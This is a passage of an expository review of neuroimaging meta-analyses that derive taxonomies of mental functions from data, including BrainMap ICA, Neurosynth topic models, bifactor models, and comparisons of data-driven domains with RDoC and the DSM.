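Brain imaging articles usually report each contrast, a comparison between two conditions, as a table of peaks. These are the points where activity differed most, each given as three coordinates in a standard brain. BrainMap stores these coordinates with its curators' description of each contrast. For *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, Smith, Fox and colleagues (2009) took 7,342 sets of peaks from BrainMap, drawn from more than 1,600 articles and nearly 30,000 participants. They turned each set back into a rough image by placing a blur 12 millimetres wide around every peak, then arranged the images in a table with one row per contrast and one column per voxel.

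They reduced the table to 20 dimensions and ran independent component analysis on the result. Each component has a brain map, showing which voxels belong to it, and 7,342 weights, one per contrast, showing how strongly the contrast expresses that map.

The algorithm used no information about the tasks. Smith and colleagues added this information afterwards, using 66 "behavioural domains", such as "action–inhibition" and "cognition–language–speech", to which BrainMap's curators assign contrasts. For each component, they scored each domain by averaging the weights of its contrasts and correcting for some domains being much more common than others. A component with high weights on speech contrasts therefore gets a high score for speech.

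Smith and colleagues also scanned 36 people who lay at rest for six minutes, and analysed those scans separately in the same way. Ten of the 20 components from BrainMap clearly matched components from the resting scans, which also numbered 20, with spatial correlations from 0.25 to 0.79 and an average of 0.53. Three of the ten cover visual areas. The others cover the cerebellum, movement and touch, hearing, "executive control", a pair of frontoparietal networks that mirror each other on the left and right, and the default mode network, a set of regions that are usually less active during tasks than at rest. They judged the unmatched components to be artefacts or harder to interpret. *ICN_Atlas*, a software tool for describing brain activity, includes a 20-component analysis of BrainMap that counts 18 components as networks and two as noise, so the number of networks depends partly on the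 criteria for counting a component as one.

*Replication of Resting State-Task Network Correspondence and Novel Findings* (2018) reports finding the same ten networks in whole images from the Human Connectome Project, a large American scanning study whose participants did only seven tasks. The networks look much the same whether people do thousands of different tasks, seven tasks or nothing at all, so they may have more to do with how brain regions are connected than with how mental processes divide. Smith and colleagues note that networks of this kind persist in sleep and under anaesthesia.

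The psychological interpretation comes entirely from BrainMap's categories, and it is not always clear-cut. The component that Smith and colleagues call executive control scored highly for inhibition, emotion and pain, which psychologists usually treat separately. One visual component scored highly for orthography, the study of spelling, and they presume this is because spelling experiments show people written words. They did not adjust for how often each kind of task appears in BrainMap, which they admit makes the components somewhat arbitrary. If researchers had published half as many studies of vision, some of the visual components might have merged.

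### Topics from the text of articles

Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Relations Between Mind, Brain, and Mental Disorders Using Topic Mapping*, started from what researchers write. They used the full text of 5,809 articles in Neurosynth and a standard topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. The model treats each article as the result of a simple random process:

1. Each topic gives every term in the vocabulary a probability.
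2. Each article has its own mixture of topics, such as 70% working memory and 30% emotion.
3. For each word of the article, the process picks a topic at random according to the mixture, then picks a term at random according to that topic.

The probability of a term in an article is therefore

P(term | article) = Σₖ P(term | topic k) × P(topic k | article)

If "maintenance" has a probability of 0.10 in the working memory topic and 0.01 in the emotion topic, its probability in the example article is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073. Although people don't write articles this way, the algorithm can work backwards from the words in all the articles to estimate which topics and mixtures would make those words likely. Terms that often appear in the same articles end up in the same topic.

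The first attempt produced many topics about methods and turns of phrase, so Poldrack and colleagues removed every term from the articles except those for 605 mental concepts in the Cognitive Atlas. This left a median of 127 terms per article. The resulting topics were easier to interpret, but they could only be new groupings of terms that psychologists already use, so a mental process without a name could not appear.

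To link topics to the brain, the researchers placed a sphere with a radius of 10 millimetres around each reported peak. For every topic and voxel, they then used a chi-squared test to check whether an article's use of the topic was related to whether it reported activity there. Topic 93, whose leading terms were "emotion" and "valence" (how pleasant or unpleasant something is), was associated with activity in the amygdala on both sides of the brain, the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes and the medial prefrontal cortex. Other studies had already linked these regions to emotion.

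Topic 61, on working memory, was associated with the expected frontal and parietal regions, but articles on this topic were less likely than others to report activity in the right amygdala. Poldrack and colleagues present this as unexpected, since some studies have reported amygdala activity during working memory tasks. They also caution that such associations may reflect the tasks used. Memory experiments often use letters and digits, which are unlikely to evoke emotion, so the result might be due more to the choice of materials than to memory itself.

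Automatic extraction also fails to distinguish the different senses of "working memory", and it counts the term even when it is negated, as in "working memory was not involved". It links coordinates to whole articles rather than to the contrasts that produced them. The average topic appeared in 292 articles, or between six and seven topics per article, and each reported location counts towards all of its article's topics. If an article reports one contrast for memory and another for emotion, the locations for emotion also count as evidence about memory.

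Neurosynth has since grown to more than 15,000 studies, but *Atypical local brain connectivity in pediatric autism spectrum disorder?* notes that it still does not separate increases in activity from decreases. This is a particular problem for the default mode network, where regions that become less active during memory tasks could appear to be used for remembering.

A more basic limitation is that Poldrack and colleagues derived the topics from text alone and looked for matching brain activity afterwards. If researchers often mention two processes together, the model tends to group them even when they involve quite different brain regions. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) presents a later model that fits words and brain locations together, so both help determine the topics.

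### Tasks, hidden components and locations in one model

Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2014), in *Functional Specialization and Flexibility in Human Association Cortex*, also used a joint model, but with tasks in place of text. They assumed that a task engages several cognitive components and that several overlapping brain regions support each component. They fitted the model to 10,449 contrasts from BrainMap, whose curators had sorted them into 83 kinds of task.

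The model estimates two sets of probabilities at once: how likely each task is to recruit each component, and how likely each component is to activate each voxel. It combines them as follows:

P(voxel | task) = Σ꜀ P(component c | task) × P(voxel | component c)

This is the formula for topics, with tasks in place of articles and voxels in place of words. A task that recruits two components equally should produce the average of their two brain maps. The algorithm cannot recover the two maps from that task alone, because many pairs have the same average. It can separate them only if other tasks recruit the same components in different proportions, so it needs a wide range of tasks.

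The published version has 12 numbered components. *Dissociating frontoparietal brain networks with neuroadaptive Bayesian optimization* (2018) used some of them as targets for new experiments. It describes component 8 as a ventral (lower) frontoparietal network and component 9 as a dorsal (upper) one. These names give each network's location but not its mental function.

The model can also describe regions like the insula that are active in many tasks. Regions are specialised if they take part in only one component and flexible if they take part in several. According to FreeSurfer's *Nested Cognitive Ontology Estimated From 10,449 Experiments*, the download page for the results, frontal and parietal regions range from highly specialised to highly flexible. In separate scans of 1,000 people at rest, regions specialised for the same component had strongly linked activity. The connections of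 flexible regions to specialised ones also strongly predicted which components the flexible regions took part in. These findings are useful support for the model because the resting scans were not used to estimate the components.

However, this method uses people's task labels as input, whereas Smith and colleagues added labels only at the end. The 83 categories contain about 126 contrasts each on average, and two contrasts from the same category may isolate different processes. If the model finds that a task recruits two components equally, every contrast in that category may engage both, or half may engage one component and half the other. The estimated probabilities would be the same in both cases, but in the second the category should be split. Overly broad categories could also make a region look flexible.

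### A general factor and narrower ones

The methods so far rely on peaks, which leave out most of what the scanner measured. A list of peaks omits the size and shape of each active area and the strength of the response away from the peak. It also omits regions just below the significance threshold, which makes them indistinguishable from regions with no response. Smith and colleagues blurred every peak by the same amount, regardless of the size of the original area, which is one reason their BrainMap networks show slightly less detail than some of the resting-state networks.

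Bolt, Nomi and colleagues (2017) add, in the preprint *Data-Driven Extraction of a Nested Structure of Human Cognition*, that there is no universal standard for which peaks to report. Their method depends on measuring how similar two brain maps are, and their main concern is that peaks measure this poorly. They therefore used whole images, including values that did not reach significance. The successful replication of the ten networks suggests that coordinates are good enough for finding broad networks, so the lost information probably matters more for comparing individual tasks.

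Whole images were much harder to find. NeuroVault, a website where researchers can upload them, had 369 public collections in August 2016, but only 17 contained maps that met Bolt and colleagues' criteria. They ended up with 108 maps, 84 from NeuroVault and 24 from the Human Connectome Project, compared with Yeo and colleagues' 10,449 contrasts.

They divided the brain into 950 regions and made a table with regions as rows and maps as columns. They then applied factor analysis to the maps, with regions in the place that people have in an analysis of test scores. Their version, called a bi-factor model, has one general factor that can affect every map and several sub-factors that mainly affect some of them. In the simplest case, the activity of region r in map m is

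x(r, m) = a(m) × G(r) + b(m) × S(r) + error

Here G(r) is region r's score on the general factor and S(r) is its score on a sub-factor. The loadings a(m) and b(m) measure how much each factor contributes to map m.

The general factor accounted for 52% of the variance and nine sub-factors for another 31%. Of the 108 maps, 94 loaded significantly on the general factor. Frontal and parietal regions that are active in many demanding tasks had positive scores on it, and much of the default mode network had negative scores. Bolt and colleagues interpret the general factor as a process of "focused awareness" that takes different forms in different situations. For example, solving matrix puzzles and mentally folding paper both loaded on a sub-factor that they interpret as attention to visual and spatial material. A gambling task, mental subtraction and a 2-back task loaded on another, which they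 interpret as attention to short-term memory.

Bolt and colleagues' choice of maps makes a general factor more likely. They kept only contrasts that compare a task with its baseline and left out those that subtract one active condition from another. Subtraction removes activity that the two conditions share, while comparison with baseline keeps it. In most brain-scanning experiments, this shared activity includes looking at a screen and pressing buttons. The general factor includes visual and motor cortex, and they suggest that button presses may explain the motor part. The 14 maps that did not load on the factor came from simple movements and from listening. Bolt and colleagues think these activities need little focused attention, but they also involve little complex visual material, so either could explain why the maps did not load.

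The nested structure also depends partly on the method. Many rotated sets of factors fit the data equally well, and Bolt and colleagues used a rotation designed to produce a general factor, so finding a general factor this way is not evidence that one exists.

Bolt and colleagues therefore tested simplified versions of the nested model and two alternatives. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.50 for the nested model, 0.42 for a model without a general factor, and 0.39 for a model that grouped maps by the study they came from. The nested model fit best, but all three fell well short of the 0.90 that researchers usually want. They also tested the nested model on the same maps they had used to build it.

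The poor fit of the study-based model shows that differences between studies do not explain the overall pattern, though they could still explain a particular sub-factor. For example, the gambling and 2-back tasks both come from the Human Connectome Project, so the same people did them in the same scanner. The analysis appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* later in 2017. *Data-Driven Extraction of a Nested Model of Human Brain Function*, the NeuroVault page that holds the resulting maps, also describes one general factor and several sub-factors from 108 maps.

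### How many components?

The four analyses produced between 10 and 130 groups, partly because they grouped different things and partly because the researchers chose the number of groups in different ways.

| Study | Who chose the tasks | Number of groups and reason for it | Who named the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | researchers whose articles are in BrainMap | 20, to match earlier work on resting brains; 70 for more detail | Smith and colleagues, helped by BrainMap's categories |
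| Poldrack and colleagues | researchers whose articles are in Neurosynth | 130, which best predicted the terms in unseen articles | nobody; each topic has a number and a list of leading terms |
| Yeo and colleagues | researchers whose articles are in BrainMap; its curators defined the 83 categories | 12 in the published version, from a series with different numbers | nobody at first; later users named some by location |
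| Bolt and colleagues | researchers who uploaded images; designers of the Human Connectome Project | 10, the number of components stronger than in shuffled data | Bolt and colleagues, from the maps that loaded on each |

Poldrack and colleagues chose the number of topics by cross-validation. They divided the articles into eight parts, fitted models with 10 to 250 topics to seven of them, and measured how well each model predicted the terms in the eighth. This is a reasonable way to choose a model of text, but the number of topics that best predicts researchers' vocabulary isn't necessarily the number of mental functions. For example, "working memory" is one of the two leading terms in topics 61, 70 and 111. There could be several kinds of working memory, or different groups of researchers may only write about it in different ways.

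The best number of topics also depends on other settings. It rose sharply when Poldrack and colleagues let the software adjust how topics spread their probability over terms, so they kept values from an earlier study. They also ran the model on 55 terms for mental disorders, and cross-validation gave 60 topics, more than the number of terms. Several of these topics were identical, so they used 29 topics instead.

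Bolt and colleagues used a different rule, parallel analysis. They shuffled the values within each map 10,000 times and kept only the components that explained more variance than the corresponding ones in the shuffled data. This guards against treating noise as a pattern. But the number of components still depends on the 108 maps they had, and a collection with more varied tasks could give a different number.

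With 10 topics, Poldrack and colleagues found a single language topic, which included "meaning", "reading" and "comprehension". With 50, these terms fell into separate topics, and with 100 and 250 the topics divided further. So whether reading and comprehension belong to the same mental domain depends on the number of topics in the model. Poldrack and colleagues conclude that many levels of detail contain useful information, even though cross-validation selects only one.

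Similarly, Smith and colleagues found three visual networks in the brain in their 20-component analysis, and eight that matched between BrainMap and resting brains in their 70-component analysis. The network for movement and touch split into left and right halves, so a finer analysis may separate the two sides of the body without separating two mental functions. Yeo and colleagues' components also divided into subcomponents as the number of components increased, which is why FreeSurfer's page describes the result as a nested ontology.

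As the number of groups rises, it is encouraging if existing groups divide rather than reshuffle, because reshuffling would make the coarse and fine versions contradict each other. But a diagram of the splits can make them look more orderly than they are. Poldrack and colleagues linked each language topic to the topic it correlated with most at the previous level, so every topic has exactly one parent, even if it resembles several almost equally. The evidence for a real hierarchy is the strength of those correlations, which they print beside the links.

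Some purposes do not require choosing a single number of networks. Dadi (2020) describes sets of 64 to 1,024 brain networks, derived from whole images in 27 studies, that researchers can use to summarise scans before further analysis. A set of 1,024 networks can help predict what a person was looking at even if the networks do not correspond to 1,024 separate mental functions.

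## Do domains derived from data describe the brain better than those drawn up by experts?

One way to compare domains derived from data with those psychiatrists and psychologists already use is to build a taxonomy from part of the evidence and check whether its links between mental functions and brain structures also hold in the rest. *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (Beam, Potts and colleagues, 2021) did this with more than 18,000 articles. Its domains predicted the unseen articles somewhat better than two expert frameworks did. It is less clear whether this result reflects how the brain is organized or how neuroscientists write about it.

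### The expert frameworks

The US National Institute of Mental Health developed the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) in 2009 to guide psychiatric research. Experts divided mental function into broad domains, of which there are now six. Negative valence systems deal with threat and loss, and positive valence systems with reward. Cognitive systems include attention, perception, language and working memory. The other three are social processes, arousal and regulatory systems (which include sleep and wakefulness), and sensorimotor systems.

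The other framework is the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM), which psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders from their symptoms. Beam and colleagues used nine of its categories, including depressive, anxiety, bipolar and psychotic disorders. Many patients meet the criteria for several disorders at once, and patients with the same diagnosis can differ biologically, which is why the institute started RDoC. The DSM is easy to outperform because it was never meant to be a list of brain functions. RDoC is a more interesting comparison because its experts intended to link each domain to brain circuits.

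### From articles to domains

Beam and colleagues collected 18,155 articles that report coordinates of brain activity: 3,346 from BrainMap, 12,676 from Neurosynth, and 2,133 whose coordinates they extracted with a program. In a random sample of 250 articles, 88% used fMRI. The researchers matched all 605,292 coordinates to an atlas of 118 brain structures, such as the left amygdala. A coordinate near a boundary counted towards every structure that might contain it, but each structure counted only once per article. The average article had about 34 structures, more than a quarter of the atlas, so the record of where activity occurred is coarse.

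For the mental side, they compiled a list of 1,683 terms from public sources, including RDoC itself, BrainMap's categories and the Cognitive Atlas. The list mixes constructs ("emotional memory") with stimuli ("face") and tasks ("face identification task"). They left out the names of brain structures, since an article that mentions the amygdala is likely to report activity there. Terms from the list occur 4.8 million times in the articles' 128 million words.

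They then divided the articles at random. They used 12,708 to build the domains, 3,631 to choose settings such as the length of each domain's list of terms, and the remaining 1,816 for the final test of prediction.

To group the structures, Beam and colleagues first measured how strongly each term was linked to each structure, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(term, structure) = log [P(term and structure) / (P(term) × P(structure))]

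The top of the fraction is the share of articles with both the term and the structure, and the bottom is the share expected if the two were unrelated. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 articles report activity in a structure. If a rare term appears in 100 articles, 20 of those would report the activity by chance. If 60 do, the term's PMI is log 3, or 1.10. If a common term appears in 2,000 articles, 400 would report the activity by chance, and if 600 do, its PMI is only log 1.5, or 0.41.

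Each structure then has a profile of 1,683 PMI values. Beam and colleagues grouped structures with similar profiles into circuits using *k*-means, a clustering method that assigns every item to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This method places every structure in exactly one circuit, and they acknowledge that this suits the insula and the anterior cingulate badly.

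PMI finds terms that are distinctive of a structure, but these can be too rare to describe it well. None of the 25 terms with the highest PMI for the left amygdala appeared in more than 0.2% of articles. Beam and colleagues therefore described the circuits using the correlation between the presence of a term and the presence of the circuit's structures. This measure favours common terms. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.10 for the rare term and 0.125 for the common one, whereas PMI ranks the rare term higher. For the circuit containing the left amygdala, the leading terms were "fear", "emotion" and "memory", each of which appears in more than 10% of articles.

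Each circuit started with its 25 best terms. The researchers then tried shorter lists, down to five terms, and kept the length at which terms and structures best predicted each other in the second set of articles. A circuit and its list of terms form a domain. An automatic rule named each domain after the term most connected to the others on its list by appearing in the same articles. Nobody had to look at a brain map and decide what it was for, but the name still had to come from the researchers' vocabulary.

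### Six domains, or eight, or twenty-two

Beam and colleagues repeated the procedure for every number of circuits from 2 to 50. Solutions with 6, 8 and 22 domains had the best combined scores on the three tests described below. They chose six for the comparison because predictions improved little beyond that and a short list is easier to interpret. RDoC also has six domains, which makes the comparison fairer. They stress that no number of domains is optimal, and every number they tried did better than chance.

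The six domains are memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Some of the names are misleading. "Memory" covers the amygdala and other parts of the temporal lobe, and includes emotional terms. "Manipulation" has a frontoparietal circuit and combines perceiving a stimulus with responding to it. "Cognition" mixes terms for emotion and cognitive control. "Reward" strongly resembles an existing category, RDoC's positive valence domain, but has a more specific circuit.

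Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022), a news article about the study, points out that none of the six domains is a domain for emotion. But this depends on the number of domains chosen. With eight, "memory" splits into a memory domain centred on the hippocampus and an emotion domain centred on the amygdala.

### Three tests against RDoC and the DSM

Beam and colleagues had to express the expert frameworks in the vocabulary of brain imaging before comparing them with their own. For each RDoC domain and DSM category, they looked for terms that researchers use in similar contexts to the original terms, and kept the list closest in meaning to the originals. They then linked each list to the brain structures that appeared with it more often than would be expected by chance.

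The first test, reproducibility, measures how well brain activity predicts terms in unseen articles, and how well terms predict activity. To predict terms, a classifier takes the brain structures reported in an article and estimates whether the article uses a domain's terms more than average. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random article that uses the terms more than average higher than a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

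The second test, modularity, measures how well a framework divides the literature into distinct subfields. Beam and colleagues assigned each article to the domain it most resembled, then divided the average distance between articles in different domains by the average distance between articles in the same domain. A ratio of 1 would mean that articles in different domains are, on average, no farther apart than articles in the same domain. They based distance on Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared terms and structures divided by the total number in both sets. If an article has 60 terms and structures, a domain has 40, and they share 20, their similarity is (2 × 20)/100, or 0.40. The third test, generalisability, uses Dice similarity to measure how closely each domain resembles the individual articles assigned to it.

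The table gives 99.9% confidence intervals for the advantage of the data-driven domains. The modularity and generalisability figures come from 5,447 articles that the researchers did not use to build the domains, though they used two-thirds of these articles to choose settings.

| Test | Advantage over RDoC | Advantage over the DSM |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility, predicting terms from structures (AUC) | 0.019 to 0.073 | 0.032 to 0.111 |
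| Reproducibility, predicting structures from terms (AUC) | 0.020 to 0.049 | 0.055 to 0.091 |
| Modularity (ratio of distances) | 0.031 to 0.044 | none reported with six domains; 0.007 to 0.026 with nine |
| Generalisability (Dice similarity) | none reported | 0.051 to 0.179 |

The data-driven domains have a small advantage over RDoC in predicting terms. Given 100 pairs of articles, each with one that uses a domain's terms and one that doesn't, the data-driven classifiers would put about two to seven more pairs in the right order than the RDoC classifiers. All six RDoC domains also did better than chance, as did every DSM category except psychotic disorders. When Beam and colleagues repeated the test with neural networks in place of the simpler classifiers, the advantage over RDoC was significant at the 99% level but no longer at the 99.9% level, and the advantage over the DSM only just passed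 the 95% level.

The modularity result surprised them because the DSM divided the literature better than RDoC did. Part of the reason may be that the DSM has nine categories and RDoC has six, since modularity tends to rise with the number of domains. But going from six to nine data-driven domains raised modularity by only about 0.007 to 0.024, while the DSM led RDoC by at least 0.027. A category can therefore pick out a recognisable subfield without corresponding to a brain function. Researchers who study depression, for instance, may share terms and methods just because they work on the same disorder.

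The data-driven domains also had an advantage in how Beam and colleagues chose the terms. For these domains, they picked terms that correlated with brain structures and set the length of each list by how well it predicted activity, whereas they picked the terms for RDoC and the DSM by meaning alone. When the classifiers predict terms, they use the same information about all 118 structures for all three frameworks, so only the lists of terms differ. The final test used new articles, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the advantage. But RDoC might have done better if Beam and colleagues had trimmed its lists in the same way. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the experts' categories and how much to the words chosen to represent them.

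### Does replication show anything about the brain?

A more serious objection is that the unseen articles are a random sample of the same literature, so they share the vocabulary, favourite tasks and reporting habits of the articles used to build the domains. Suppose the amygdala had no special role in fear, but fear researchers usually examined it first and reported whatever they found there. "Fear" and the amygdala would then appear together in both sets of articles. A taxonomy built from one set would predict the other, even though it reflected only where fear researchers look.

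Beam and colleagues accept much of this. They say that researchers may be more inclined to look for mental functions that psychologists have already described well, and to treat them as stable things, and that analyses restricted to chosen regions can confirm false assumptions about what those regions do. They expect these biases to affect both the terms and the coordinates in their data. In her doctoral thesis, *A data-driven ontology of brain function* (2020), Beam measured discrepancies between the text of articles and the coordinates they report, and concluded that incentives to publish influence how neuroscientists interpret their images.

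They reply that experts who draw up a framework by discussion have the same biases. That is true, but it doesn't resolve the problem with this test. If the literature is consistently biased, a taxonomy learned from it should predict those biases better than one agreed by a committee, even if neither describes the brain correctly.

If the original domains merely reflected vocabulary, domains built from text alone should be much the same. Beam and colleagues built six such domains as a control, grouping the terms by how often they appeared together. This text-only set had domains for emotion and inference but none for reward or manipulation, and it resembled RDoC and the DSM more closely than the original set did. The brain coordinates therefore did change the result. However, the analysis compares the domains' contents, not how well they predict unseen articles, so it doesn't establish that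 the coordinates made the domains better. The coordinates also depend on reporting habits, because researchers decide which regions to analyse and which peaks to publish.

In her thesis, Beam tested the domains outside the imaging literature by scoring the notes from more than 20 million healthcare visits on how similar their language was to each domain. These scores predicted later psychiatric prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths better than diagnoses recorded as present or absent. However, the comparison was uneven because a graded score carries more information than a yes-or-no diagnosis. The domains performed about as well as other frameworks designed for psychiatry. That is respectable for a framework with no clinical purpose, but it is not evidence that the data-driven categories are better.

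### Testing RDoC on whole-brain images

Whole images avoid two of these problems, because they include every region, whether or not the researchers thought it worth reporting, and a computer can group them without using the text of the articles. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues, 2025) used 84 images from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. Most came from the NeuroVault collection that Bolt and colleagues assembled for their study of a general factor. Quah and colleagues left out that study's images from the Human Connectome Project because they came from the same people and resembled each other more than they resembled the rest.

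About 70% of the original collection involved RDoC's cognitive domain, so the researchers chose a more balanced set of 37 images to build their models and kept 47 for testing. They assigned each image to an RDoC domain by comparing its task description with RDoC's definitions. No image fitted the arousal and regulatory domain, so they tested only five of RDoC's six domains.

Quah and colleagues measured how well four models reproduced the observed correlations between images. Two models grouped the images by RDoC domain, with five specific factors, and two used eight specific factors derived from a factor analysis of the images. Each pair included a model with only the specific factors and a bifactor model, which added a general factor as in Bolt and colleagues' analysis. Three of the measures (RMSEA, CFI and TLI) mainly assess fit. The other two (AIC and BIC) also penalise a model for each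 extra parameter, which matters because the data-driven models have more specific factors.

RDoC did reasonably well at grouping the images, as 32 of the 37 were strongly related to the factor for their own domain. But the data-driven bifactor model fitted better than either RDoC model. The result held up in most of the tests:

| Images | Best model by fit | Best model after penalising complexity |
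|---|---|---|
| 37 used to build the models | data-driven with general factor | data-driven without general factor |
| 47 held out | data-driven with general factor | same on BIC; tied with RDoC plus general factor on AIC |
| 36 maps built from Neurosynth coordinates | data-driven without general factor | data-driven without general factor |

In the last row, the only alternative was RDoC without a general factor. Quah and colleagues left the general factor out of this comparison because maps built from coordinates are too sparse to overlap much.

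A data-driven model came first or tied for first every time, but it was not always the same model. The version without a general factor had the best penalised scores on the original images but did unexpectedly badly on the held-out ones, and Quah and colleagues could not find an error to explain this. The evidence that RDoC can be improved is therefore more consistent than the evidence for any particular replacement. Quah and colleagues also describe the overall fit of all the models, including the data-driven ones, as "not optimal".

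Some of the improvement comes from including a general factor, which RDoC could adopt without changing any of its domains. Adding one to RDoC improved its fit on every measure, and this expanded RDoC tied with the data-driven bifactor model on one penalised measure in the held-out images. It is unclear whether the factor represents a mental function. Like Bolt and colleagues' factor, it includes much of the visual cortex, which Quah and colleagues attribute partly to most tasks using screens. The only two images unrelated to it came from experiments in which people pressed a button when they heard a sound.

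Nearly all the differences have *p*-values below 0.001, but these exaggerate the certainty. Quah and colleagues recalculated each model's fit 5,000 times on random resamples of brain regions, then compared the models as if every resample were a new observation. More resamples would make the *p*-values even smaller without adding any data. They also resampled regions and not tasks, so the results give little idea of how the models would compare on a different collection of tasks, which is the main uncertainty for a taxonomy of mental functions.

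The held-out images are also not fully independent of those used to build the models. The 37 images used to build the models involved 6,119 of the 6,192 participants. If both totals count each person once, at most 73 people appear only in the held-out images, and many held-out images must come from studies that also supplied images for the models. The Neurosynth maps are a more independent sample, but they bring back the problem of vocabulary, because Quah and colleagues selected them by searching for topics that matched RDoC's terms.

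So using whole images partly resolves the objection. The data-driven groups cannot come from the words in articles or from selective reporting of peaks, because neither was used to form them. But psychologists still designed the tasks, usually to measure constructs they already believed in. If they always study reward with gambling games, the images could form a "reward" group because of other features those games share.

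### Individual participants

Both studies so far combined results across people, and an average can have a structure that few individuals share. In the preprint *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, Quah, Madsen and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted separate models to each of 741 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project. Everyone had done the same seven tasks, which gave 24 contrasts per person. The researchers split the participants into groups of 412 and 329 to repeat the analysis.

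In the first group, the data-driven bifactor model fitted individuals much better than RDoC did, with an average comparative fit index of 0.79 against 0.61. The second group showed the same pattern. However, 0.79 is still below the usual threshold of 0.90, and each person's data-driven model was built from the same images used to test its fit.

To address this, the researchers took components from one group of people and tested them on the other. The data-driven model performed better again, but the comparison was uneven in two ways. The researchers assigned each new person's images to whichever components they resembled, so the data-driven groups could adapt to that person while the RDoC groups stayed fixed. They also compared a data-driven model that had a general factor with an RDoC model that did not, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better groups rather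 than the general factor.

The second group consisted of new people doing the same seven tasks. This is good evidence that the patterns are not peculiar to a few individuals, but little evidence of whether the groupings would hold for other tasks. A stricter test would build domains from some tasks and use them to predict similarities and differences in activity among tasks that were left out.

The preprint also links the brain patterns to task performance, a measure that depends on neither the language of articles nor the brain images. Quah and colleagues grouped the factors from different people and averaged each group into one pattern. Among 962 participants, those whose activity was closer to one average pattern were more accurate on the working memory task, and those closer to another were more accurate at relational reasoning. The standardised effects were 0.115 and 0.088, so each pattern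 explains only about 1% of the differences between people. With a second measure of similarity, the link to working memory was somewhat stronger, but the link to reasoning accuracy narrowly missed significance.

A revised version of the study, Quah, Pirzada and colleagues' *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, adds a dataset that includes people with ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The data-driven bifactor models of brain activity also worked across these diagnoses. How closely a person's activity matched the data-driven patterns was related to the severity of their symptoms, while how closely it matched the RDoC-based patterns was related more weakly or not at all. Data-driven models fitted directly to behaviour also did better than RDoC in both datasets, but results differed between the datasets on whether behaviour has a general factor.

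## Has brain data split, merged or added a mental category?

A new set of domains can fit brain images better than RDoC does without changing what psychologists believe about any particular mental process. Studies of individual categories bear on those beliefs more directly, and they have three possible outcomes. Researchers may confirm a category by finding that brain activity divides where psychologists expected. They may discover a selective response, meaning activity that is much stronger for one kind of thing, such as faces, than for others. Or the results may lead psychologists to split, merge, add or drop constructs.

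A selective brain response does not by itself revise the list of mental categories. If researchers found a patch of cortex that responded only to pictures of bicycles, they would have learned something about the brain, but nobody doubted that people recognise bicycles. The finding would change the list only if it led psychologists to treat recognising bicycles as a separate process from recognising other objects.

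*Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates* is a clear case of brain data confirming existing categories. The researchers scanned adults under 40 while they did twelve tasks. Factor analysis of their performance produced four abilities (retrieving episodic memories, reasoning, speed of processing and vocabulary), and an analysis of their brain activity also produced four groups. However, the researchers had picked tasks that psychologists already thought would measure different abilities, so a new category was unlikely to appear.

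### Components of cognitive control

Cognitive control is the ability to guide behaviour by goals instead of habits, and psychologists often divide it into components. In *Towards an ontology of cognitive control* (2010), Lenartowicz, Kalar, Congdon and Poldrack tested four of the usual ones: response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics* (Figdor, 2011), a reply to the study, describes the method. The four terms came from an earlier text-mining project that measured how often various terms appear with "cognitive control" in PubMed. Lenartowicz and colleagues tested whether the brain activity reported in BrainMap for studies of each component predicted which label the studies used.

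Response selection, which means choosing between possible actions, was clearly distinguishable, and the other labels were less so. Lenartowicz and colleagues concluded that response selection is probably a real process, while the weaker labels may refer to functions that are "manifest only in the minds of cognitive scientists". Taken literally, this would be a reason to drop those labels from the list. OECS describes the study's position more mildly, as keeping the categories that imaging can reliably tell apart and revising the rest.

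Figdor denies that a construct's failure shows it doesn't exist, and thinks it more likely that researchers measure the weaker constructs with badly matched tasks. For instance, if "task switching" covers two kinds of task with different patterns of activity, the right response would be to split the label rather than drop it.

There are other possible reasons for the failure. *Defining an Ontology of Cognitive Control Requires Attention to Component Interactions* (2011) argues that the components of control interact, so differences between tasks may not correspond directly to differences between components. One of its examples is working memory and the gating process that controls what enters it. A task that keeps updating memory would engage both, and two real processes that usually occur together are hard to separate with any method. Poldrack (2010), in *Mapping mental function to brain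 structure*, argues that the usual imaging strategies may be fundamentally unable to find selective links between mental functions and brain structures. If so, we can learn little about a mental function from a missing link.

The success of response selection is also ambiguous. Its tasks included choice reaction time, in which people press one of several buttons depending on what appears, and the Simon task, in which they choose a button based on a feature of an item, such as its colour, and ignore which side of the screen it is on. Both involve quick choices between buttons, so the label may have stood out because its tasks are so similar. Figdor also wants to rule out a small sample as the explanation for the result.

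Other researchers classify the Simon task differently. *Distinct neural activation patterns of age in subcomponents of inhibitory control*, which pools fMRI studies, counts it as a test of "cognitive inhibition", along with the Stroop task. So some of the evidence for response selection could equally be evidence for a kind of inhibition.

That meta-analysis supports splitting inhibition in two. It found stronger activity in the left superior parietal lobule, near the top of the brain towards the back, for cognitive inhibition than for response inhibition (withholding or cancelling an action). The researchers attribute the difference to people shifting their attention more in tasks like the Stroop. But the researchers sorted the tasks into two kinds before comparing them, so the brain data supports a split psychologists had already proposed. The tasks also differ in other ways; for example,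 people respond on every trial of the Stroop task but sometimes have to do nothing in tests of response inhibition.

### Faces, scenes and food

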